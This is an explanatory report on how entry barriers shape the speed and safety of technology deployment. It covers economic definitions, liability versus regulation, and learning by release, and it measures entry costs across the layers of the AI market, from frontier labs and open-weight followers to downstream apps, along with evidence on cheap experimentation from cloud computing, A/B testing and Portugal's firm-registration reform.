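# How low barriers to market entry affect the speed and safety of technology deployment

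## Entry barriers, early release and who bears the harm

A developer can put a new phone app on sale within days of finishing it, while a new drug needs years of trials before anyone may sell it. Apple checks every app submitted to its store and on average reviews 90 percent of submissions in less than 24 hours, according to its *App Review* page. Among 405 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2020, the median time from first human trial to approval was 8.3 years (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*). A new firm usually waits longer, because it must raise money and find a candidate drug before any trial starts. For the nine companies in *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, the median time from first financing to approval was 13.5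 years.

In the broadest sense, an entry barrier is any cost, rule or disadvantage that a new firm (an entrant) must overcome before it can sell in a market. Firms already in the market are incumbents. Low barriers are usually expected to let more firms try more things and to lead to earlier deployment, meaning release to users outside the team that built the product. A firm can release an artificial intelligence (AI) product about as fast as an app, but some of the harms people fear from AI are closer to those of a bad drug, or worse.

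### What counts as a barrier

Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about which obstacles count as barriers to entry. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement to two definitions. Joe Bain (1956) defined a barrier as anything that lets incumbents keep their prices above the competitive level, and so earn high profits, without attracting new firms. George Stigler (1968) defined it more narrowly, as a cost that entrants must bear and incumbents do not. Most readers of Stigler add "and did not", which excludes any cost that incumbents also paid when they entered.

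The definitions differ on large start-up costs. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) shows how with a small model. Buyers take a quantity 1 − P at price P, production costs nothing, and a firm must pay a sunk cost F to enter, which it cannot recover by leaving. A monopolist does best by selling 0.5 units at a price of 0.5, which brings in 0.25. If N entrants join the incumbent and each firm chooses its output given what the others produce, every firm takes in 1/(N+2)². With one entrant, that is 1/9, or about 0.11.

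Now suppose F is 0.12 for every firm. A second firm would pay 0.12 to earn 0.11, so it stays out, and the monopolist keeps charging 0.5. This is a barrier by Bain's definition but not by Stigler's, since the incumbent also paid 0.12. Stigler's definition is just as awkward if the incumbent entered for free and entrants pay 0.01. That counts as a barrier, but seven entrants can still make money, and the price falls to about 0.11. Schmalensee argues that the number of entrants depends on their own entry cost, regardless of what the incumbent paid.

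McAfee and Mialon doubt that a large start-up cost is enough to keep entrants out. They argue that an incumbent may profit by cutting output to make room for a newcomer, so scale deters entry only if customers find it costly to switch. Schmalensee's model contradicts this. Its incumbent cuts output from 0.5 units to 0.33 and customers can switch freely, but the entrant still loses money when F is 0.12. The start-up cost deters entry because it is sunk. A firm that could recover it on leaving could enter, undercut the monopolist for a while and leave.

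Some barriers meet neither definition. The OECD's *Barriers to Entry* (2006) gives an example from the economist Harold Demsetz, in which a city issues a limited number of taxi licences and sells them at the market price. There is no barrier under Stigler's definition because every driver pays that price, and none under Bain's because the price absorbs the profit. Yet the limit on licences prevents anyone from adding a taxi. The OECD's background note therefore endorses no definition and uses "barrier" for anything that tends to delay or prevent entry. That is the sensible choice for a question about release dates, since a two-year delay matters even if the market eventually opens.

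Entry barriers can usefully be grouped by source into cost, legal and customer barriers. Cost barriers are sums that a firm must commit before it earns anything, such as the price of a factory, a research programme or a large run of computing. Legal barriers include licences, patents, safety standards and pre-market approval, which requires an authority to review a product before it goes on sale. Some legal barriers exist for good reason, and the OECD note gives the example of safety rules for firms that haul nuclear waste. Others apply only to newcomers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* (2017) describes pollution rules that bind new plants and exempt old ones, a clear example of a barrier in Stigler's sense. Customer barriers include familiar brands, the trouble of switching, and network effects, where a product is worth more to each user the more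 people use it.

These kinds of barrier can reinforce one another. For a drug start-up, trials are both a legal barrier and a cost barrier, because the law requires them and somebody has to pay for them. An app developer faces little of either, but may find that nobody wants to leave the app they already use.

### Easy to enter, hard to win

That last case shows why ease of entry, the number of rivals and the gain from being first need to be measured separately. Demsetz's taxi market may have thousands of competing drivers even though no new ones can enter. Entry may be very easy on a coach route with a single operator, since any coach firm could move a vehicle there next week and later withdraw it. Economists call such a market contestable, and in theory the threat of entry alone keeps the price down. The OECD note adds that this hit-and-run entry appears to be uncommon in practice. It also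 warns against inferring barriers from past entry, because a market with no newcomers may be so competitive, or so far in decline, that no firm wants to join.

First-mover advantage is the extra market share that a firm keeps because it released before its rivals. If two equally good messaging apps came out on the same day, each might end up with half the users. If one instead comes out six months earlier, people join the app their friends are on, and the market settles at 70 to 30, the early firm's advantage is 20 points of market share. A third messaging app is still cheap to write, and the store will still review it in a day, but it faces a customer barrier that the leader did not. The OECD note criticizes Stigler's definition because it does not clearly account for the fact that the first firm met no rival brands and had all the demand to itself.

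The number of competitors is a poor guide to how early firms will release a technology, because their reason to hurry also depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. That advantage can be small, or even negative if followers learn from the leader's mistakes. Two firms that would each gain a lot from being first may both rush, and so release earlier than twenty firms that would gain little.

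### Who pays when something goes wrong

Rushing a product to market becomes a public problem when mistakes harm people other than its maker. External harm is the harm to those people that the maker is not charged for. Liability is the part of a product's harm that the maker must pay for.

Suppose a firm can release a product now or spend six more months testing it. Releasing now earns the firm an extra $10 million but adds $15 million of expected damage to bystanders, and nobody else gains from the earlier date. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would test. If the victims can recover only 40 percent, the firm's liability is $6 million and the external harm is $9 million. The firm then gains $4 million by releasing now, while society as a whole loses $5 million, so the deployment is premature by society's standard. Competition can increase the $10 million gain, but even a monopolist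 with no prospective rivals would release early under these conditions.

Governments can check a product before sale, or let the firm sell it and make the firm pay for any harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors that decide between these approaches. The first is knowledge. A firm often understands the risks of its product better than any official does, which favours leaving the decision to the firm and holding it liable for harm. The other factors are whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether victims might never sue, perhaps because the damage is spread thinly or its source is hard to trace, and the administrative cost of each system. Shavell formalises the argument in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) and concludes that using both approaches is generally better than using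 either alone, since each is weak for a different reason.

Liability deters a firm less when the firm can't pay for the harm it causes. A company with $2 million in assets that does $50 million of damage can lose only $2 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend on preventing the other $48 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. If low entry barriers bring in many small firms, liability becomes a weaker deterrent even though the law hasn't changed.

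Liability can keep firms out of a market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, start from the fact that courts make errors. A careful firm may lose a case it should have won, and this risk discourages entry and innovation. A safety standard set before sale, with lower or no penalties for firms that comply, can therefore bring in more firms than liability after harm alone. Some evidence also suggests that liability can discourage innovation. Galasso and Luo (2022), cited in Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability.

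### When release is a good way to learn

All this assumes that the size of the harm is known, at least on average. With a new technology it often is not, and early release may be the quickest way to find out. Gans models this argument with two periods. Full release brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ the technology is harmful and also does damage d in each period, where d is larger than b. Only use can reveal whether it is harmful. If it is, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of people who have the technology.

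Let b be 1, d be 3 and μ be 0.4, and let the second period count as much as the first. Full release has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 in the first period, so a regulator who considered only that period would refuse. By the second period, everyone knows whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the regulator withdraws it and the second period is worth 0. If it is harmless, which has a probability of 0.6, the second period is worth 1. The total expected value is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so release is worth it.

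If nobody can withdraw the technology, the knowledge still arrives but nobody can act on it, so the second period is worth −0.2 like the first. The total is −0.4, which is worse than the 0 from keeping the technology off the market.

In general, withdrawable release is worthwhile when μ is below (1+δ)b/(d+δb), where δ is the weight on the second period. (Gans's printed formula has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the proof give a plus.) With the numbers above, the limit is 0.5. Withdrawal stops further damage but does not undo damage already done, so if d were 10, the limit would drop to about 0.18. A product that can do enough harm in its first month is a bad candidate for learning by release, even if its maker can withdraw it in the second.

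A partial release can be the best choice even when a product cannot be withdrawn. If the chance of harm is lowered to 0.3 and d stays at 3, releasing to everyone at once is worth 0.2 and waiting until the second period is worth 0.1. Releasing to half the users first, and to the rest if no harm appears, is worth 0.3. The half release exposes fewer people to permanent damage and still gives an even chance of discovering it.

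AI products differ in how easily a firm can withdraw or change them after release. A firm that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down or alter it, although shutting it down gets harder once hospitals or banks have built their work around it. Once a firm publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, it cannot recall the copies.

The other assumption to watch is that society learns about a technology's risks only by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about the risks as time passes, and they conclude that adoption should be gradual. If damages are large and grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress even calls for slower adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning, and for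 side effects that appear only after a technology has been widely used for long enough. Their case for holding back rests on option value, because a firm that scales up irreversibly today cannot become small again if bad news comes next year. The drawback is the benefit that people forgo in the meantime if the news turns out to be good.

The case for early release therefore depends largely on how a particular harm can be discovered. If laboratory tests would reveal it, releasing the product first exposes users to a harm that could have been found without them. But a long delay may teach very little about a harm that arises only from what millions of users do with the product.

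### Permission first or correction later

Two older positions in technology policy start from opposite defaults. In one, set out in Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default", with problems dealt with if they appear. Anyone who wants to stop an experiment has to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Thierer's main argument is that restrictions cause losses nobody sees. For example, commercial use of the Internet was banned until 1989, and the people who upheld the ban could hardly have imagined what it was preventing. Thierer adds that people usually adapt to new technologies and learn how by living with them.

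Under the precautionary principle, developers should show that a technology is safe before releasing it. Thierer, who opposes the principle, describes it as requiring proof that an innovation will cause no harm, a standard hardly any product could meet. Versions used in practice are less strict. The FDA requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective, but it approves many drugs with side effects. In AI, a 2023 open letter called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months while they and outside experts agreed on safety protocols. The case for precaution is strongest, and the earlier arguments for release fail, when the people at risk are not the ones who profit, the firm could never pay for the damage, and no one can take the product back.

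According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Thierer grants that the case for precaution is strongest where harm could be "clear, catastrophic, immediate, and irreversible". The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, but the word "immediate" is hard to defend. It excludes irreversible harms that build up slowly, even though a slower release yields the most information about harms of that kind.

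## Measuring how easy it is to enter an AI market

The barriers to entering the AI market differ so much between its layers that each layer should be measured separately. A student can publish an AI app in a weekend, while a company that wants to train one of the world's best models needs billions of dollars. The four layers to measure are training a frontier model, developing an open-weight model that follows the frontier, selling a product built on another firm's model, and publishing an agent or app as an individual.

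The figures to look for in each layer are the money a newcomer must commit before its first sale, the time it needs to reach that sale, and the number of independent newcomers that have recently entered. The last figure needs the most care because, as the OECD note warned, a lack of newcomers does not prove that a market is closed.

### Training a frontier model

A frontier developer trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Some of the best figures on these developers' costs come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and disclosed its accounts in 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its computing bill for the first half of that year was $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this. The outlet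 estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or about $1 billion a month, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

That sum covers several models, failed experiments and the staff's everyday use of Claude, so a focused newcomer could spend less. But Anthropic took in $16.29 billion from customers in those six months and can pay for much of its next model out of sales of the last one, while a newcomer has to raise the money first. The expense keeps most firms out, although it hardly counts as a barrier by Stigler's narrow definition, since incumbents pay the same computing bills.

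In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. On those figures, it became a leader using only about $10 billion of investors' money on top of what customers paid. The remaining $131 billion matters because suppliers of computing power want assurance that a buyer can honour its contracts, and Anthropic's commitments total roughly $800 billion.

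Funding does not make entry quick, either. Anthropic links its recent growth to computing capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and says that customers still want more than it can supply. A newcomer that orders a large amount of capacity today might also wait 12 to 18 months for it.

Data and staff are harder to price. Developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. This requires many automatically scored practice tasks, known as environments. The leading American labs pay "astronomical sums" for new ones, according to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. *Old Moats for New Models*, by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, describes much of the skill staff need as craft learned by trial and error. It compares this to early genetic engineering,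 where newcomers needed long apprenticeships with the pioneers.

Interconnects counts just four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Newcomers have still reached the frontier. Anthropic, for example, is only about five years old.

### Following the frontier with an open-weight model

A follower can save money by letting others find out what works. Interconnects reports that the fast followers, many of them Chinese, buy training environments later at a steep discount. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million. That figure leaves out salaries and the earlier research and experiments, though people often quote it as the cost of the model.

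The time needed to enter the market depends heavily on what a firm already has. Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December 2026, 11 months after starting the development pipeline behind it, according to AI Central's *Amazon Endorses Open Weight*. Amazon already had its own chips, a huge cloud business and an earlier family of models, so 11 months is close to a best case. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that can look like a sudden arrival, was founded in 2019 and released the first model in its GLM series in 2021, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

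Many more firms have entered the market for open-weight models than have entered at the frontier. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* covered 13 significant developers in late 2025. The number of models is much larger but is a poor measure of competition, since only 23 of the 324 open models in *How far behind is open-source AI?* beat every open model before them.

One cheap way to enter the market is distillation, which means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word. If the teacher gives word i the probability p<sub>i</sub> and the student gives it q<sub>i</sub>, training reduces −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log q<sub>i</sub>, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Developers of closed models rarely reveal the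 full probabilities, so a follower usually sends the teacher many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce the good ones.

In 2023 a Stanford team used distillation to make a model called Alpaca. The team paid OpenAI less than $500 to have a teacher model write 52,000 sample instructions and answers, then spent less than $100 training a small version of Meta's Llama model on them. These costs were low because Meta had already paid to train Llama and OpenAI had already paid to train the teacher. Distillation also requires access to a teacher model, so on its own it helps a developer catch up rather than take the lead.

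Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much today's followers owe to distillation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judges that distillation from Claude clearly helped Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, but was far from the whole explanation. Lambert also thinks that people give distillation too much credit and training environments too little. Both views are informed guesses, but both imply that cutting off access to the models being distilled would slow followers without stopping them.

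### How far behind the followers are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general capability index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The lag grows every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by the time of Raschka's comparison. Moonshot therefore followed within 64 days, but a user downloading the model in December got a level of capability that was 93 days old. Neither figure accounts for models that the leading labs have trained but not released.

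In cybersecurity, the lag is about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the top open-weight model on the cyber index of Epoch AI, a research group, was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Some of the difference from Raschka's figure is due to timing, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not out yet. But in May, Epoch AI had put the average lag on its general index at four months, so dates and methods probably don't explain all of the difference.

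General indexes may make followers look more capable than they are because they rely on public tests. Developers can buy or build practice tasks that resemble a well-known test, which raises scores more than ability on unfamiliar work. According to *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, open models trail by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

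Hacking may also be unusually sensitive to small drops in a model's reliability, because breaking into a network takes many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 13 percent.

Some of the delay may be deliberate. Z.ai announced it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

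The lag between open-weight models and the frontier on cyber tasks seems to be shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone planning around a dangerous capability can reasonably assume that a comparable model will be free to download three to seven months after a closed release, probably closer to seven for hacking.

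### Selling a product built on another firm's model

A downstream firm builds its product on another company's AI model. It might sell a tool that checks contracts and pay the model's owner for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes. The firm doesn't train a model itself, and a small team can have a simple product on sale within weeks.

Model fees have fallen fast. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, the average price of a paid token fell by 83 percent between early January and mid-November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Customers bought 44 times as many tokens and spent 7.6 times as much. The average also falls when buyers switch to cheaper models, so the price of any given model may not have fallen that much.

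Open-weight models give buyers a cheaper alternative to closed models. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index, at 60 percent of the price. Amazon's Ergo launched at a tenth of the price of the closed models it trails, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*.

A firm can also download an open model for free and run it itself, but the hardware may be very expensive. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's top-end processors. The best open model that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below the overall leader, a much bigger gap than the three points in the headline comparison. Most downstream firms will therefore keep renting.

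Finding and keeping customers is the larger cost, especially when the model's owner competes for them. Anthropic sells its own programming tool, Claude Code, which has 54 percent of the enterprise coding market according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). A start-up selling a rival tool built on Claude therefore buys its main input from a competitor.

Sources disagree about how easily customers can switch models. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract and could leave. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp spending data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). PitchBook's analysts, however, argue that customers have built Claude Code so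 deeply into their software and compliance systems that they would not replace it with a better rival model.

How easily a firm can change AI supplier depends on what it uses the model for. A firm that uses a model to summarise emails can switch with a few lines of code and some retesting, while one that has spent a year fitting an agent into its systems has far more to redo. The Ramp figures don't show how easy switching is, because a firm that adds Anthropic may keep paying OpenAI. Usage on OpenRouter makes switching look easier than it usually is, because developers go there to choose among models.

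### Publishing an agent or app alone

An individual faces almost no barrier to releasing an AI product. Apple has long charged developers $99 a year to distribute apps through its App Store, and its review usually takes less than a day. Someone who posts the code for an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks in several steps) on a public website may need no approval.

New entrants can also get good models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Renting a larger model costs more but can replace scarce expertise. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

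Nobody has to register an agent, so any count of these entrants is a guess. More than 2 million developers were using OpenAI's programming interface by November 2023, as Azoulay and colleagues note, but that figure includes both companies and hobbyists. The difficulty for a lone developer is getting noticed among so many others. Obscurity limits what they can earn, but it does little to keep a harmful tool from a few determined people who are looking for it.

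### Will complementary assets keep the market concentrated?

Azoulay and colleagues predicted in 2024 that a few firms would dominate the development of general-purpose models even if the know-how spread. They build on the economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that innovators profit either by keeping their knowledge from rivals or by controlling complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to turn an invention into a business. For example, the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate synthetic insulin more than two decades after key patents expired, because their brands and distribution protected them.

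For AI, Azoulay and colleagues list six such assets: computing power, systems for serving a model to users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback that improves the model. A rival could copy a model and still lack all six. Safety procedures are on the list because strict rules may favour firms that already have testing teams, much as European privacy law seems to have increased concentration among web service providers.

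Azoulay and colleagues support their argument with the leak of Llama's weights in March 2023, a week after Meta had begun taking requests for access. By the end of the year, 30 percent of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Customers nevertheless kept flocking to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that newcomers would mostly end up building applications on the leaders' models. They thought the best hope of preventing control by a few firms was a "rogue" technology giant, such as Meta, that gave its models away to help its other businesses. Even then, they expected most newcomers to stay in applications.

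Later entrants have contradicted part of this. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not technology giants, yet they make their own models that come within months of the frontier. Amazon fits the rogue role better, because it gives Ergo away and sells the chips and cloud services that run it.

The forecast has been more accurate on revenue. Closed providers received 96 percent of what customers spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic there were open-weight. The revenue share may have changed in the year between these figures, but cheap tokens bring in little money even at high volume.

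Anthropic's rise is harder to reconcile with the idea that incumbents can use these assets to keep newcomers out. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Google, which is also a direct competitor. When several companies own a scarce asset, each may earn more by selling access than by refusing it. Azoulay and colleagues allowed that newcomers might take some of the top places in a concentrated market, which is roughly what has happened. Complementary assets have limited the number of leading companies without determining which companies those are.

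### How to avoid miscounting rivals

The most common mistake is to count firms that resell the same model as independent competitors. Suppose 100 apps offer legal advice and each has 1 percent of sales. Sixty run on model A, 30 on B and 10 on C. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares, and one divided by that sum gives the equivalent number of equal-sized rivals. The result is 100 if each app is counted separately, but about 2.2, or 1/(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), if apps that use the same model are counted as one competitor.

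The right number depends on the question. The 100 apps do compete on price and design. But if model A gives dangerously wrong advice about custody law, 60 of them may give it on the same day, and if its owner doubles the price, all 60 must pay it or switch models. The same caution applies to the models derived from Llama in 2023, because dozens of models with different names could share the same inherited flaws.

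Thousands of new apps also don't show that it is easy to start developing frontier models. The apps are cheap to build because a few firms have spent billions on the models they use. If one of those firms closed, the number of apps might barely change for months, even though a quarter of the leading developers had gone. Regulators overlook the same difference between app and model developers when they treat all "AI companies" alike, because a lone developer can't afford what Anthropic can.

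| Layer | Main costs | Money and time to enter | Recent entrants | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Computing power, new training data, experienced staff | About $1 billion a month at Anthropic for training, research and internal use; capacity bought 12–18 months ahead | Four substantive closed providers, including Anthropic, about five years old | Raising the money and securing computing power |
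| Following with an open-weight model | Computing power, cheaper training data, staff | $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3's final run alone; 11 months for Amazon, which already had chips and staff | At least 13 significant developers in late 2025; Amazon joined in December 2026 | Earning money from a model that anyone can download |
| Selling a product built on another firm's model | Model fees, product design, sales | Fees per token, with the average price on OpenRouter down 83 percent in 2026; weeks for a simple product | No reliable count of firms; over 2 million developers on OpenAI's interface by late 2023, hobbyists included | Winning customers, sometimes from the model's owner |
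| Publishing an agent or app as an individual | The developer's own time, small fees | $99 a year and about a day's review at Apple; often no review for code posted online | No reliable count, since nobody has to register | Getting noticed |

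## Estimating how much easier entry speeds up experimentation

Lower entry barriers speed up experimentation mainly by making it cheaper to test whether an idea works. When a trial costs little, a firm can test many unlikely ideas and pay for a full launch only when a trial goes well. The number of extra trials depends on how far the cost falls and on how many ideas were previously just too expensive to test. Whether society benefits from these trials also depends on how much the failures harm other people.

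### The value of a cheap trial

Suppose an idea costs 10 to launch, has a 5 percent chance of success and pays 100 if it succeeds. A firm that launches without testing loses 5 on average, since 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5. If a trial can show beforehand whether the idea will succeed, the firm launches only in the 5 percent of cases where it will earn 90 after the launch cost, so the trial is worth 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. This is option value, since it comes from being able to delay the decision until the firm knows more. The firm will run the trial if it costs 0.5 but not if it costs 5.

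At a cost of 0.5, the firm gains 4.0 on average from each trial. But if 95 percent of trials fail and each failure does 5 of damage to outsiders, the expected harm is 4.75 per trial. The firm still wants to run the trial, even though society loses 0.75 on average. Society would gain only if each failure did less than about 4.2 of damage.

Cheaper trials also change which ideas firms try. A trial that costs 5 pays for itself only if the idea has a better than 5.6 percent chance of success (5 ÷ 90). At a cost of 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.56 percent. Ideas at the threshold then fail about 179 times for every success, up from 17. If each failure does the same damage, the harm per success at the threshold grows about tenfold. But each failure may do less damage, because cheap trials are often small.

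A test can be worth paying for even if a project that passes it will probably still fail. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, describe a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of paying $10,000, for an expected loss of $10. A test has a 10 percent chance of going well, and a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10 percent. The project would then have an expected profit of $890, so an investor should pay up to a tenth of that, $89, for the test. Tests of this kind usually check whether a product works or sells, so a product can pass without anyone examining its risks.

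How a firm makes a trial cheaper affects who is harmed if it fails. Kerr and colleagues give the example of TerraPower, a nuclear start-up that can simulate the inside of its reactor on a supercomputer. In the past it would have had to build a whole plant, at a cost of several billion dollars, to learn whether the design worked. Software firms often save money by releasing a "minimum viable product", such as a website with a tenth of its planned functions, to see whether anybody wants it. Unlike a failed simulation, a failed release can harm people outside the company who use the product. A firm may also skip its own trial and learn from a rival's release.

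### What happened when start-ups became cheaper

Investors benefit from cheap trials because they are bad at predicting which start-ups will succeed. Kerr and colleagues studied US start-ups that received their first early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent lost money for their investors. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the investment, but those few produced about half of the total gross return. Partners at one successful venture capital firm scored each start-up when they first invested, and the correlation between their scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

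Industry observers cited by Kerr and colleagues estimated that an Internet firm that would have cost $5 million to set up a decade earlier could start for under $50,000. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) uses Amazon's 2006 launch of cloud computing to measure how such savings affect entry. After the launch, start-ups could rent computing power in small amounts instead of buying enough computers to meet demand that might never come.

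Ewens and colleagues compared sectors that stood to gain from the cloud, such as software and online retail, with sectors that did not, such as drugs and semiconductors. They measured how the difference between the two groups changed after 2006. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. It relies on the assumption that the groups would have followed similar trends without the cloud. The data covered 8,961 start-ups that raised their first round of venture capital between 2002 and 2010.

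First rounds in the affected sectors became 15 to 27 percent smaller relative to those in other sectors. This saving is substantial but far smaller than the hundredfold drop that observers described. Cheap servers don't reduce salaries, and the affected sectors included some firms that gained little from the cloud. The data may also exclude firms that could now start with $50,000 and never approached a venture capitalist.

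The number of newly funded firms rose from about 375 to over 700 a year in the sectors affected by the cloud, and from about 350 to 450 in the others. If the affected sectors had grown only as fast as the rest, they would have reached about 480 a year. By this rough calculation, the cloud increased the number of newly funded start-ups by about 45 percent.

The additional start-ups were riskier. Start-ups in the affected sectors failed more often after 2006, but those that raised a second round had gained 15 to 20 percent more in value than comparable firms elsewhere. This suggests that investors were backing more long shots, since a firm's value rises more when it succeeds if success had seemed unlikely. If the extra firms had simply been worse, the survivors should not have gained more.

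Their founders were also younger and less likely to have started a company before, yet investors were 14 to 21 percent less likely to take a seat on the board. Cheaper entry therefore brought in less experienced founders and led investors to supervise them less. The effect on safety is uncertain because directors appointed by investors mostly look after the investors' money. But a start-up without such a director has fewer people who might question a hasty release.

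Several checks support the conclusion that the cloud caused these changes. The effects largely disappeared when Ewens and colleagues moved the assumed launch date a year earlier or later, and excluding smartphone-related firms or the financial crisis year of 2009 made little difference. Firms that survived three years had raised as much money in total as such firms had before the launch. The cloud had let them postpone their large investments until they knew more, and trials are valuable because they allow this.

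### Cheaper tests on users

An online firm can test ideas without starting a new company by running A/B tests, in which it shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, tracked 35,918 technology start-ups from April 2015 to July 2018 and recorded when each used A/B testing software. Incumbents can buy the same software, so the study is evidence about cheap trials rather than entry barriers.

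Firms that used the software had 280 percent more page views than firms that did not, but most of this gap came from other differences between the firms. When Koning and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, the gap shrank to 46 percent. It fell to about 12 percent when they also controlled for the firm's other web tools, and to 8.5 percent when they added its growth trend.

Users of the software also launched new products at a 9 to 18 percent higher rate. They became more likely both to pass 100,000 page views in a week and to have no page views at all. The firms that dropped to zero tended to be younger. A quick failure can be good for founders, who can move on to a better idea, but any customers they had must find another supplier.

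*Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, the published version of the study, reports a much larger improvement in performance, of 30 to 100 percent after a year of use. The researchers could not assign the software at random, so this estimate depends heavily on how they adjusted for other differences between firms. For instance, hiring an ambitious product manager might lead a firm both to start testing and to grow. The finding that firms that test tend to launch more products is easier to trust than any one figure for growth.

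Factors other than price also kept firms from testing. Only 17 percent of the start-ups ever used A/B testing software, although the market leader, Optimizely, offered a free plan until December 2017. Hundreds of firms stopped using Optimizely when the plan ended, so even a modest price deterred some. Most had never started, perhaps because a test is of little use to a firm with no ideas to compare or too few visitors to compare them.

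### Which firms enter when the paperwork gets easier

Portugal provides a cleaner test of lower entry barriers because its government removed one directly. Before 2005, registering a company there took 11 procedures, 20 forms, 54 to 78 days and almost €2,000. The government then opened one-stop shops where a founder could register a company in an hour for €360. The shops opened at different times in different counties. In *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?*, Branstetter, Lima and colleagues used this variation to compare the number of new firms in each county in the months just before and just after its shop opened.

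The shops increased the number of new firms by about 17 percent and the number of jobs at new firms by about 22 percent. The additional firms were mostly small firms in farming, construction and retail. Branstetter and colleagues found no clear increase in high-technology industries. Firms founded after the reform were about four percentage points less likely to survive for two years.

The additional firms were probably weaker than that average suggests. Of every 117 firms that started after the reform, about 100 would have started anyway. If those 100 survived as often as before, the other 17 must have been about 28 percentage points less likely to survive for the average to fall by four. About 83 percent of new firms lasted two years before the reform, which implies a rate of only about 55 percent for the additional ones, with a wide margin of error.

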